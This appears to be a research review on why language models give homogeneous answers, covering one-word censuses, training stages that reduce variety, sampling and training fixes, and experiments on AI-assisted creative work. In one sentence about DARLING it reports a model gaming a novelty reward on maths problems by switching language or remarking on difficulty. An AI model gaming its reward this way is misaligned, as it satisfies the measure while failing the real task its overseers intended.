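*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) covers many more models and doesn't use embeddings. Parikh gave 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, eight times each, and told them to reply with one word. Two answers count as the same only if they are the same word, apart from plurals and spelling variants, so the comparison doesn't need a similarity threshold.

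Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and Sahara 99% for deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. The top answer's share was 58% in the median category and 23% in the most varied one, virtues, where the top answer was honesty. When the request was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

Of the 122 different words the models picked, "serendipity" ranks 113th by how often it appears in ordinary text, so the models aren't just giving the most common words. The one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement either, at least for trees, because oak still came first in 95% of replies when the limit was removed.

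For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first examples that American students had listed around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Among the students, 31% listed oak as their first tree. Another 14% listed orange as their first fruit, but the models gave orange in only 3 of 828 answers.

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States. The models named it only twice in 820 answers, and most of their answers were spread across countries such as Japan, France and Canada. The students may have agreed more here because they share a home country, while the models have none.

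Each model answered eight times and each student once, so Parikh also compared them using only each model's most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full student data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

This is still a loose comparison. The students were writing lists, and a person asked to name only one tree may think about it differently. Wording can also change the result a lot. Diamond made up 30% of the models' answers for "a gemstone" but 88% for "a precious stone", the phrase in the student survey. Parikh used the survey's wording for the six categories where the wording differed. On the other hand, the students were a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers.

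There is also little reason to want a surprising answer to "Name a tree", and the census doesn't show that the same models would agree on the plot of a story. It does show that agreement extends beyond the first choice. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for "an unusual fruit". The models named twelve different fruits, up from four when they were asked for any fruit, but durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers.

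Some models are much less conventional than others. To measure this, Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which is high when other models rarely give that answer:

surprisal = −log₂((c + 1) / (N + V))

Here c is the number of times the other models gave the answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers in the category. Suppose the other models named a cheese 832 times, chose cheddar 700 of those times, and named 20 different cheeses in all. Cheddar would score about 0.3 bits, and a cheese that no other model named would score nearly 10.

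A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. The scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. Some high scores came from models whose answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Others came from models with a steady but unusual preference, such as Claude Fable 5, which named gouda as its cheese all eight times. Fable 5 adds variety across models, but someone who repeatedly asks it for a cheese will get the same answer each time.

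### Are newer models more alike?

Patel and colleagues looked for a trend across 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* once and listed unusual uses for ten objects. Patel and colleagues grouped the models by release date into nine periods, then compared answers from different providers within each period.

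The average distance between lists of uses fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 real requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that these results didn't depend on the largest model families, Patel and colleagues redrew the sample 1,000 times with one model per family in each period. Both trends were downward in all 1,000 samples.

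Response length may explain part of the larger fall. Each list of uses went into the embedding model as a single text, and two long lists have more chances to overlap than two short ones. Patel and colleagues did not control for length, and they suggest checking it in future work.

Patel and colleagues had only one answer per request, so they also could not separate variety within each model from differences between models. The distances would shrink if each model had become more repetitive, even if the models' typical answers had not moved closer together.

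Qiu and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per request from each model so they could track repetition within a model and similarity between models separately. They studied 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with one release from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Models became more repetitive on most measures over that period. The average distance between a model's own answers fell significantly on 17 of the 25 measures and rose significantly on five.

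Different models, however, mostly became less alike. The distance between them changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of those. The largest increase was in how they end their replies. They became more alike in some other habits, such as whether they use lists.

Qiu and colleagues found that the distance between models fell by 10% when they compared embeddings of whole answers, as Patel and colleagues did, but rose by 9.6% when they matched answers sentence by sentence. Both results can be right if newer models' answers are more alike in general subject but less alike in their particular points. Sentence matching agreed better with people's ratings of meaning, which is a reason to give it more weight. But the five families are a much smaller sample than Patel and colleagues' twelve providers, and the models in them differ in size from year to year, so the disagreement remains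 unresolved.

The evidence that individual models still repeat themselves is more consistent. Schaeffer and colleagues tested mostly newer models on the metaphor requests and found that responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues found for older models.

The census suggests that the trend differs between companies. Parikh found that surprisal fell over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, which means their answers became more conventional. Surprisal also fell modestly across the six largest providers overall, but the decline was too weak to distinguish from chance once Parikh compared models of similar size. Anthropic's Claude models account for much of the uncertainty. They became more conventional up to Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score of all 105 models, but some later ones were less conventional. Claude Sonnet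 5.5 scored 1.98, close to the 2.06 of GPT-3.5, one of the oldest models in the census.

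## Why do models return to the same choices, and can training or sampling change that?

Many of the answers that models repeat seem to come from the text they first learn from, and later training makes those answers more frequent. Some of the variety lost in this process consists of mistakes and isn't worth recovering. Developers can recover some of the rest by rewarding variety during training, and users can recover some by asking for several answers at once.

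### What the base model already favours

A chatbot starts out as a base model, which developers train on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Some of its favourite answers, such as "serendipity", are rare in that text, so the simplest explanation, that it favours the most common answers, can't account for all of them.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had three small base models complete metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When the prompt was only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same prompt, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers.

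A base model continues the kind of document it is given, and stock metaphors are probably common in cheerful assistants' replies. Examples also affect the choice of metaphor. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of the answers about time compared it to a river and 17% to a thief. After three less familiar ones, only 27% used a river, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other comparisons.

A base model therefore doesn't have one fixed level of variety. It is also unclear where its preferences come from. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often a comparison appeared in the training text did not by itself predict whether the models would favour it.

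### Imitating chosen examples

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers.

To see what this step adds, Fortier and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of which covered the five subjects they were testing or used the comparisons they were looking for. For most of the five subjects, the trained model still used one comparison clearly more often than any other, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. The team then added one training metaphor about each subject. When these metaphors used the model's most common comparisons, the average share of answers using those comparisons rose from 39% to 69%. When the metaphors used food instead, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning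 and eaten at noon", the model did not adopt the food comparisons.

They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That slightly overstates the result, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to learn it. Even the single food metaphors reduced the favourites' average share to 32%. The experiment also used only one small model and about a thousand examples, while commercial developers may use millions.

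*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make a model's answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. Some models start out more varied than the answers they are supposed to match, and fine-tuning can correct this as well as too little variety.

### How preference training sharpens the odds

Next, developers usually train the model on preferences. Raters compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour familiar text, and they derive how this affects the model.

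Let p(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y. Suppose raters' scores depend partly on quality and partly on familiarity:

score(y) = quality(y) + α × ln p(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias towards familiar text. Training looks for new probabilities that give a high average score without moving too far from the old ones, and a setting called β controls how heavily it penalises movement. The best solution is

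new p(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(score(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Putting the first formula into the second gives

new p(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base model's probabilities raised to a power above 1.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 2.3, even though the raters didn't find the first joke any funnier than the others. With a power of 10, the model would tell the first joke 99% of the time.

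*Verbalized Sampling* measures the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The estimate of α, the strength of this bias, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far too large to be due to chance.

Some of this may reflect clarity rather than bias, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear writing is often more predictable. The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula, because it is based on the average probability per token (a word or part of one), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If β were 0.1 and answers were 100 tokens long, the power would be about 1.06 rather than 6.7. The derivation is a good reason to expect some sharpening, but it doesn't show how much.

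### How much variety each stage removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the losses directly in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 models from Olmo 3, an open family whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They gave the models 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries and stories, and collected 16 answers to each request. They compared the answers mainly by the average embedding distance between them.

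The models belong to three lines, called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. The Think line first learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other AI models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after this imitation stage, then learned to imitate about 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through preference training and reinforcement learning, which here rewards answers that a program can check. The RL-Zero line skipped imitation and preference training. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

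| Line | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training removed little variety from the Think models, probably because they had little left. The −38 for Instruct is a partial recovery, since that line started from a model that had already lost 62%. This suggests that examples from more sources can restore variety. But the two lines also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the number of sources.

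The models lost variety in meaning rather than wording. On the story task, the Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for both Think and Instruct, while Think's vocabulary became much more varied. An AI judge still preferred their stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, but its models solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think, and their stories were hardly better than the base model's.

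Karouzos and colleagues agree with Fortier and colleagues that much of the narrowing has happened by the end of imitation training. Fortier and colleagues tested four models on the hundred requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.81 after imitation training and 0.81 to 0.84 by the end of all training.

Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the examples used in post-training as the cause, whereas Fortier and colleagues emphasise preferences already in the base model. Both can be partly right if a base model can give either varied or conventional answers, and imitating the post-training examples makes conventional answers its default. In that case, the loss of variety in Olmo 3 would probably look smaller if the base model's prompts had begun like an assistant's reply.

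The practical disagreement is harder to resolve. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to take examples from more sources, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that this would do much. The partial recovery in the Instruct line is some evidence for the advice, though even that line ended with only 34% of the base model's variety.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A model asked sixteen times to name a month with exactly 30 days might, before training, give all four correct answers, but also February and May. After one kind of training, it might give only the four correct months. After another, it might say September every time. Both kinds of training reduce the number of different answers, but the first removes only wrong answers, while the second also removes three correct ones.

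To tell the two apart, a study can measure variety twice, once among all the answers and once among only the correct ones. If variety falls just as much among the correct answers, the model has lost good alternatives. If it falls only in the full set, the model has mostly stopped making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues did this for six tasks. These are four of the results for the final Instruct model, compared with the base model:

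| Task | Fall among all answers | Fall among correct answers | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% |

The paper's text gives lower shares, most notably 38% for MBPP, but the figures above follow from its scores. The low share for HumanEval is also uncertain. Only 18% of the base model's HumanEval answers were correct, and the comparison excludes problems with fewer than two correct answers. The base model's figure may therefore come mostly from easy problems, which often have one obvious solution.

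Losing good alternatives can make a model less useful, even on tasks where every answer must be correct. Two of the Olmo 3 models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score by 15 points for the model whose correct solutions were more varied and by 7 points for the other.

Stories can't be marked right or wrong, so a study of their variety has to decide which ones are good enough to include. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that found more variety among the high-quality answers of preference-trained models than among those of other models. A base model's output can be varied partly because much of it is poor.

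The same problem arises with summaries. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning. They report that this restored no variety, but their table shows that summaries became much more varied. The summaries also got worse, so some of the added variety probably came from bad summaries. On one set of news articles, the share of summaries that an AI judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%.

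### Temperature, templates and instructions

A trained model still gives only a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one at random. Temperature, T, changes the odds first:

new p ∝ p^(1/T)

This is the sharpening formula with a different power. In the coffee example, a temperature of 2 would exactly undo the squaring and restore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But in practice temperature acts on each token rather than on whole jokes. A high temperature makes a bad word more likely at every step, which helps explain why answers turn into gibberish.

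Small changes are safer but do less. When Fortier and colleagues raised the temperature of their fine-tuned model from 1.0 to 1.2, the favourite metaphor's average share fell from 39% to 28%, but the favourite stayed the same for all five subjects.

Chat products also put each request into a template that marks who is speaking, and often add instructions the user never sees. Fortier and colleagues cite a study in which structured templates reduced variety. Their own test with "Sure! Happy to help." shows how much a few extra words can affect a base model, but the effect could be smaller in a finished chatbot, which already answers like an assistant. Website builders also add visual templates.

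### Asking for several answers at once

In Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphor tests, telling a model to be original mostly changed how it expressed its ideas. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. If training has narrowed a model to its most likely response, a request for one joke gets the stock joke about coffee filing a police report because it got mugged. When the request is for five jokes, the most likely response is a list, and the jokes in a list usually differ.

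Zhang and colleagues tested this on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 answers to each request. The scores are average embedding distances, multiplied by 100:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

A plain list provides more than half of the gain for poems and stories, and nearly 90% of it for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. However, when people rated the variety of the stories in *Verbalized Sampling* on a scale from 1 to 4, stories requested with probabilities scored 3.06, compared with 2.76 for stories from plain lists and 2.74 for stories requested one at a time.

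Both kinds of list lowered the quality of the writing somewhat, as graded by an AI model, and the drop was larger for smaller models. Larger models avoided it if they reasoned first or produced the lists over several turns. Lists also take longer and cost more. The tests counted every answer, but a user usually keeps only one. If most people keep the first joke, or the one that seems safest, their finished work may still be much alike.

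Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* describes a way to vary a model's answers without a list. The method is to prompt the model to write a random string of characters and then use it to work out its answer. Two users who make the same request should get different strings, and therefore often different answers. The company reports that this beat other approaches on NoveltyBench, a test of how many different answers a model gives.

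### Rewarding variety during training

Users can't change how a model was trained, but developers can. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduce a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to a request, and a separate model scores the quality of each. A classifier, trained on human judgements, then decides which answers say essentially the same thing. The reward for each answer is

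reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, all with a quality score of 0.9, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The other two jokes differ from all the rest and keep the full 0.9. Because the formula multiplies quality by distinctness, an unusual but bad joke still gets a low reward.

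The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column is the number of different answers on NoveltyBench, and the second is the share of comparisons the model won on AlpacaEval, a general test with an AI judge.

| Training | Different answers | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

DARLING kept the variety that quality-only training removed, and it also won more comparisons. The same pattern appeared in a larger Llama model. But the diversity reward does not explain all of the improvement in quality. Li and colleagues also dropped a step that rescales the rewards, and quality-only training without that step won 52.6% of its comparisons. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING scored slightly below ordinary quality-only training, 31.1% against 33.9%, though the margins of error overlap.

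DARLING training may make a model worse at following instructions in ways these scores don't capture. In one test, the user asked for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet, without the model's whole thought process. Before the training, the larger model replied "Amazon" all four times. Afterwards it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but added a long explanation each time.

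DivPO, one of several other training methods of this kind, trains a model to prefer answers that are both good and rare, according to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). In Li and colleagues' tests, DivPO kept more variety than quality-only training but won fewer comparisons.

The result also depends on how the reward measures variety. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the number of different answers was only 3.59. On maths problems, the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was.

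## In experiments, do people who write or brainstorm with AI produce more similar work?

People who write or brainstorm with AI usually produce more similar work, but the difference is small and depends on how the AI helps. The effect is most consistent when everyone gets ideas from the same model through the same prompt. One small experiment found no loss of variety when writers received a more varied set of AI ideas. A larger experiment found no clear loss of variety among ideas that people thought of themselves and then explained with an AI's help.

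### Eight-sentence stories

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known of these experiments. Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in Britain to each write an eight-sentence adventure story for readers aged about 15 to 24, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned writers to work alone, to have the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or to have the option of up to five. Every request used the same prompt, which asked GPT-4 for a three-sentence summary of an adventure story in the writer's setting. Writers could read the ideas but not copy and paste them. Of those who could ask for ideas, 88% asked for at least one.

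Another 600 people then rated six stories each, before learning whether AI had been used. "Usefulness" meant that a story suited its audience and could become a book that a publisher would take. The table compares the two groups that had access to AI with the writers who worked alone.

| Measure | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty (scale of 1 to 9) | +0.21 (5.4%) | +0.31 (8.1%) |
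| Usefulness (scale of 1 to 9) | +0.19 (3.7%) | +0.45 (9.0%) |
| Similarity to the group (scale of 0 to 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Writers who scored low on a common creativity test gained the most. For the test, which everyone took before starting, they listed ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. When low scorers could get up to five AI ideas, their stories were rated about 11% higher for both novelty and usefulness, which made their ratings similar to those of high scorers. The high scorers' ratings hardly changed.

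Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The AI's ideas probably caused the rise in similarity, since stories by writers who could ask the AI for one idea were 4.3 points closer to an AI idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen idea for the same setting.

### What the 10.7% is a percentage of

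Doshi and Hauser's similarity scores rose by about 1% when writers had AI ideas, from 89.96 for unaided stories to 90.83 for stories written with one idea. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) describes the scores as rising by 10.7% with one idea and 8.9% with up to five, but those percentages are shares of the range of scores among unaided stories. The highest and lowest of those scores were 8.10 points apart, and the one-idea group's rise of 0.871 points is 10.7% of that range.

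The range is a poor yardstick, because it depends on only two stories and tends to widen as a sample grows. But 1% makes the change look too small. Any two short adventure stories have a lot in common, so the scores start high and have little room to rise. Comparing a story with an average raises them further, since averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each story. The unaided stories in Wan and Kalman's own experiment scored 90.6 against their average but only 82.7 against one another. With both figures on a scale of 0 to 1, the relation is roughly

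similarity to the average ≈ √(average similarity between two works)

By this rule, Doshi and Hauser's unaided stories had an average similarity to one another of about 0.81, and stories from the one-idea group had an average of about 0.825. The average distance between two stories therefore fell from about 0.19 to 0.175, or roughly 8%. This is probably the fairest of the three percentages because it measures how much of the original variety disappeared.

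Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but tests by Patel and colleagues suggest that their ideas may be no more varied. Nguyen and colleagues found a loss of variety with a newer model, Qwen3. In their task about the disappearing stars, one person suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, another that a cloud was drifting past, and a third that aliens were draining the stars' energy. Three of Qwen3's own answers were an invisible sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

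### Nineteen studies together

Other experiments have found the same pattern with different tasks. Wan and Kalman cite studies of management consultants, people writing advertisements and people summarising scientific abstracts. Some of the similarity may not be a loss, since the AI-assisted summaries also kept more of the originals' keywords, 40% against 31%. Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that a series of studies in varied settings had shown better individual work but less variety across the group.

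*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of separate studies. It includes 19 studies that compared work made with and without AI. These supplied 61 effect sizes, because a single study often has several tasks or measures. Results from the same study are not independent, since they may share participants and an AI model. The meta-analysis therefore used a three-level statistical model, which separates chance error, differences between results within a study, and differences between studies. Without it, a study that reported ten results could count almost as much as ten studies.

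An effect size puts different measures on a common scale:

d = (mean similarity with AI − mean similarity without AI) / standard deviation

The conference version of the meta-analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives a pooled effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores within a group vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

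The pooled effect is statistically significant, but it is an average, and single studies can lie well above or below it. The story experiment's effects were about 0.55 with one idea and 0.43 with up to five, by a rough calculation from its standard errors. Both are larger than the average.

If similarity scores follow a bell curve and AI shifts the whole curve up by 0.334 standard deviations, the average AI-assisted story is closer to its group than 63% of unaided stories are to theirs. A randomly chosen AI-assisted story would score higher than a randomly chosen unaided one 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. That difference is too small for anyone to tell from a single story whether AI had made it more typical.

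The change is proportionally larger at the extremes. After the shift, about 2.3% of stories exceed the score that only 1% of unaided stories exceed, so an editor with 1,000 submissions would see about 23 highly typical stories instead of 10. The conference paper argues that an effect can be subtle in single cases but consequential when many people use similar systems, and this is one way that can happen. The exact figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, which real scores are least likely to do at the extremes.

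Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. The analysis found no strong evidence of differences between the other three kinds of task, which were writing, visual art and open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. People may rely on AI more when they need a workable solution. A shortage of workable solutions can't fully explain the result, because people without AI faced the same shortage, but AI may have led more people to the same few solutions.

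A meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if studies that found nothing were never published. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that this publication bias did not explain their result, which also held up when they repeated the analysis with different analytical choices. These are good signs, but tests for publication bias often miss it when there are only 19 studies. Pooling also doesn't correct weaknesses that most of the studies share, such as their focus on text tools.

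De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that AI use can lead people to "think alike", but the studies measured what people produced. People can hand in similar chatbot suggestions without thinking alike. A better test of their thinking is whether their ideas stay similar after they stop using AI.

### A month without ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, ran this test with 61 students, who came to a laboratory for seven days in a row. Each day the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object. They also worked on a product problem, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. On days 2 to 6, 31 of them used ChatGPT and the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on days 1 and 7, and again on day 30, when they listed uses for a sponge. These are the average similarities between their ideas for uses:

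| Day | ChatGPT group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nobody used AI) | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| 2 to 6 (average) | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 7 (nobody used AI) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 30 (nobody used AI) | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Most of the extra similarity disappeared as soon as the students stopped using ChatGPT, but some remained. The difference between the groups was larger on day 30, but the object had changed, so this doesn't show that the remaining effect grew. Without any AI, the control group's similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 over the first week, so changing the object can by itself change similarity a lot.

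Liu and colleagues conclude that the students lost the creative benefit of ChatGPT once they stopped using it, but that their ideas remained more alike. The data are less clear. On day 7, the former ChatGPT users still scored 17.6 for novelty against 13.0 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For day 30, the paper's text reports no difference in novelty, but one of its tables shows that the former users scored significantly higher. On a map of embeddings, the two groups' ideas covered equally large areas on day 7, but the former users' ideas covered a smaller area on day 30.

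The difference in similarity on day 30 was statistically significant. But each student's ideas appear in many of the pairs, so a test that treats every pair as independent overstates how certain the result is. The comparison included at most 61 students, all from one university.

If the effect is real, ordinary learning may explain it. The students had seen ChatGPT's answers about the same five objects on the same five days, and could have remembered the kinds of uses it suggested. People who ask a chatbot about different things would have fewer shared examples to remember. The meta-analysis also found signs that similarity persists, but Dolan notes that this result is based on only a few studies.

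### Ten invented storytellers

Wan and Kalman suspected that the loss of variety in Doshi and Hauser's experiment came from the fixed prompt. They ran the prompt about another planet through GPT-4 thirty times, and the plots had an average similarity of 90.99. They then had an AI model invent ten personas, each with its own cultural background, tastes and way of thinking, and asked a related model, GPT-4o, to write plots as each persona.

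Pairs of plots from the same persona had an average similarity of 87.41, compared with 82.93 for pairs from different personas. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots included a hotel drifting off into space and aliens who communicate through balloon animals. The least distinctive was Elena, a North American interested in business and graphic novels.

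Wan and Kalman then asked people to write eight-sentence stories. One group wrote unaided, another could get one plot drawn at random from the 300, and a third could get up to five. In the 97 stories analysed, those from the two AI groups were slightly less alike than the unaided ones, with average similarity scores of 90.10 and 90.23 against 90.59. Neither difference was large enough to distinguish from chance.

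With only about 32 stories in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of AI. Wan and Kalman calculate that it had a 55% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. Even so, the data are evidence against a rise as large as Doshi and Hauser's. The 95% interval for the one-plot group is about −1.4 to +0.5 points, which excludes the original +0.87. For the five-plot group it is about −1.3 to +0.6, which only just excludes the original +0.72.

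The evidence that the plots made stories more varied than unaided ones is weaker. When Wan and Kalman compared stories in pairs, those in the one-plot group were significantly less alike than the unaided stories. The difference was no longer significant under a more cautious analysis that used one average score per story.

The personas may not explain all of the drop in similarity. Wan and Kalman asked for 31 plots at a time, and requests for lists tend to produce more varied answers than separate requests do. They also used a newer model than Doshi and Hauser. Plots by a single persona were already 3.6 points less similar to one another than the plain-prompt plots were, nearly half of the 8.1-point drop for plots by different personas. No writers in the experiment received the plain-prompt plots, so the comparison with the original effect is between two separate studies.

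Nguyen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving people the same tasks with either a single model or an AI that drew on five models and a pool of personas. The mixture led to more varied work in most of their set-ups, which supports Wan and Kalman's main idea. Neither experiment can separate the effect of personas from that of other ways to vary the suggestions, but this matters little to a writer who wants a less common starting point.

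### Where the variety comes from

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether personas can make an AI's suggestions varied enough for it to replace a varied group of people. They studied 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. The others had 34 native languages between them.

The writers completed metaphors about four bad experiences, such as the most boring class they had ever attended. Each answer had the form "It feels like … This is because …". Some writers worked alone. Others first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphors, then saw five AI suggestions for the explanation only. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the average of the others on the same subject, excluding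 the explanations. Lower scores mean more variety.

| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Ideas for metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI metaphors made both groups' work more alike. Help with explanations did not clearly make the metaphors themselves more or less alike. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the embeddings, the work of people who had help only with explanations was also more alike than unaided work. The increase in similarity was at least as large as for people who received AI metaphors. People who had help only with explanations had kept their own ideas but expressed them in a more similar way.

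Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. With AI ideas, the gap in variety shrank from 0.024 to 0.006 and was no longer statistically significant. Dong and Yakura write that AI "erased" the advantage, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. A direct test of whether the gap had changed was not significant (p = 0.284), so the shrinkage could be due to chance.

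The non-native speakers could also work with the AI in their own language, and 37% of those with AI help did. Their metaphors, translated into English at the end, were the most varied on average. Dong and Yakura suggest that people who think in their own language draw on different associations. But the writers who chose their own language may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Separate readers rated the metaphors without knowing how people had written them. AI ideas raised ratings for aptness and explanation in both language groups, but for novelty and surprise only among native speakers. The gains in novelty and surprise came mostly from the weakest metaphors, so AI ideas did more to prevent poor metaphors than to produce excellent ones.

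Dong and Yakura then had three AI models complete the same tasks while playing personas that matched each writer's age, education, native language, politics and other background details. Every AI-written collection was less varied than every human one, even the metaphors by people who had received AI ideas. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about three-quarters of the variety of unaided people.

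Having the personas write in their native languages narrowed the gap but did not close it. Raising the temperature also helped, until the text became incoherent. At the highest setting, about one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words was gibberish.

### How personas can help writers but not replace them

Wan and Kalman's result concerns stories that people wrote from varied AI plots, while Dong and Yakura's simulations had no people to add variety of their own. This difference could explain most of the apparent conflict. Stories differ because of their starting points and what writers do with them. If thirty writers start from a crash on a red planet, they can still invent thirty different endings. Ten starting points give them more to work from, even if they could have thought of more varied ones themselves.

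The results for writers who received AI ideas in Dong and Yakura's experiment are also consistent with Wan and Kalman's findings. GPT-4o generated the ideas from a standard set of instructions, without personas to vary them. This set-up was closer to Doshi and Hauser's, and the outcome was similar.

The personas also differed. Wan and Kalman gave theirs different creative tastes, such as Carlos's love of comedy, while Dong and Yakura used details from a background questionnaire. Telling a model that it is a 43-year-old Polish graduate with a middling income may have little effect on how it describes a boring class.

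The results still conflict somewhat, because Wan and Kalman's plots from different personas were almost as varied as the stories their participants wrote unaided (82.9 against 82.7). The comparison is loose because the plots were three sentences long and the stories eight. An experiment could settle this by giving one group of metaphor writers suggestions from a single prompt and another group suggestions from personas like Carlos, then comparing both with people working alone.

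Such an experiment would still assign the personas at random, whereas ordinary users usually get a chatbot's standard manner unless the platform varies it or they ask for something else. If many users asked for the same comic storyteller persona, their stories could become alike in a new way.

### Short tasks with little at stake

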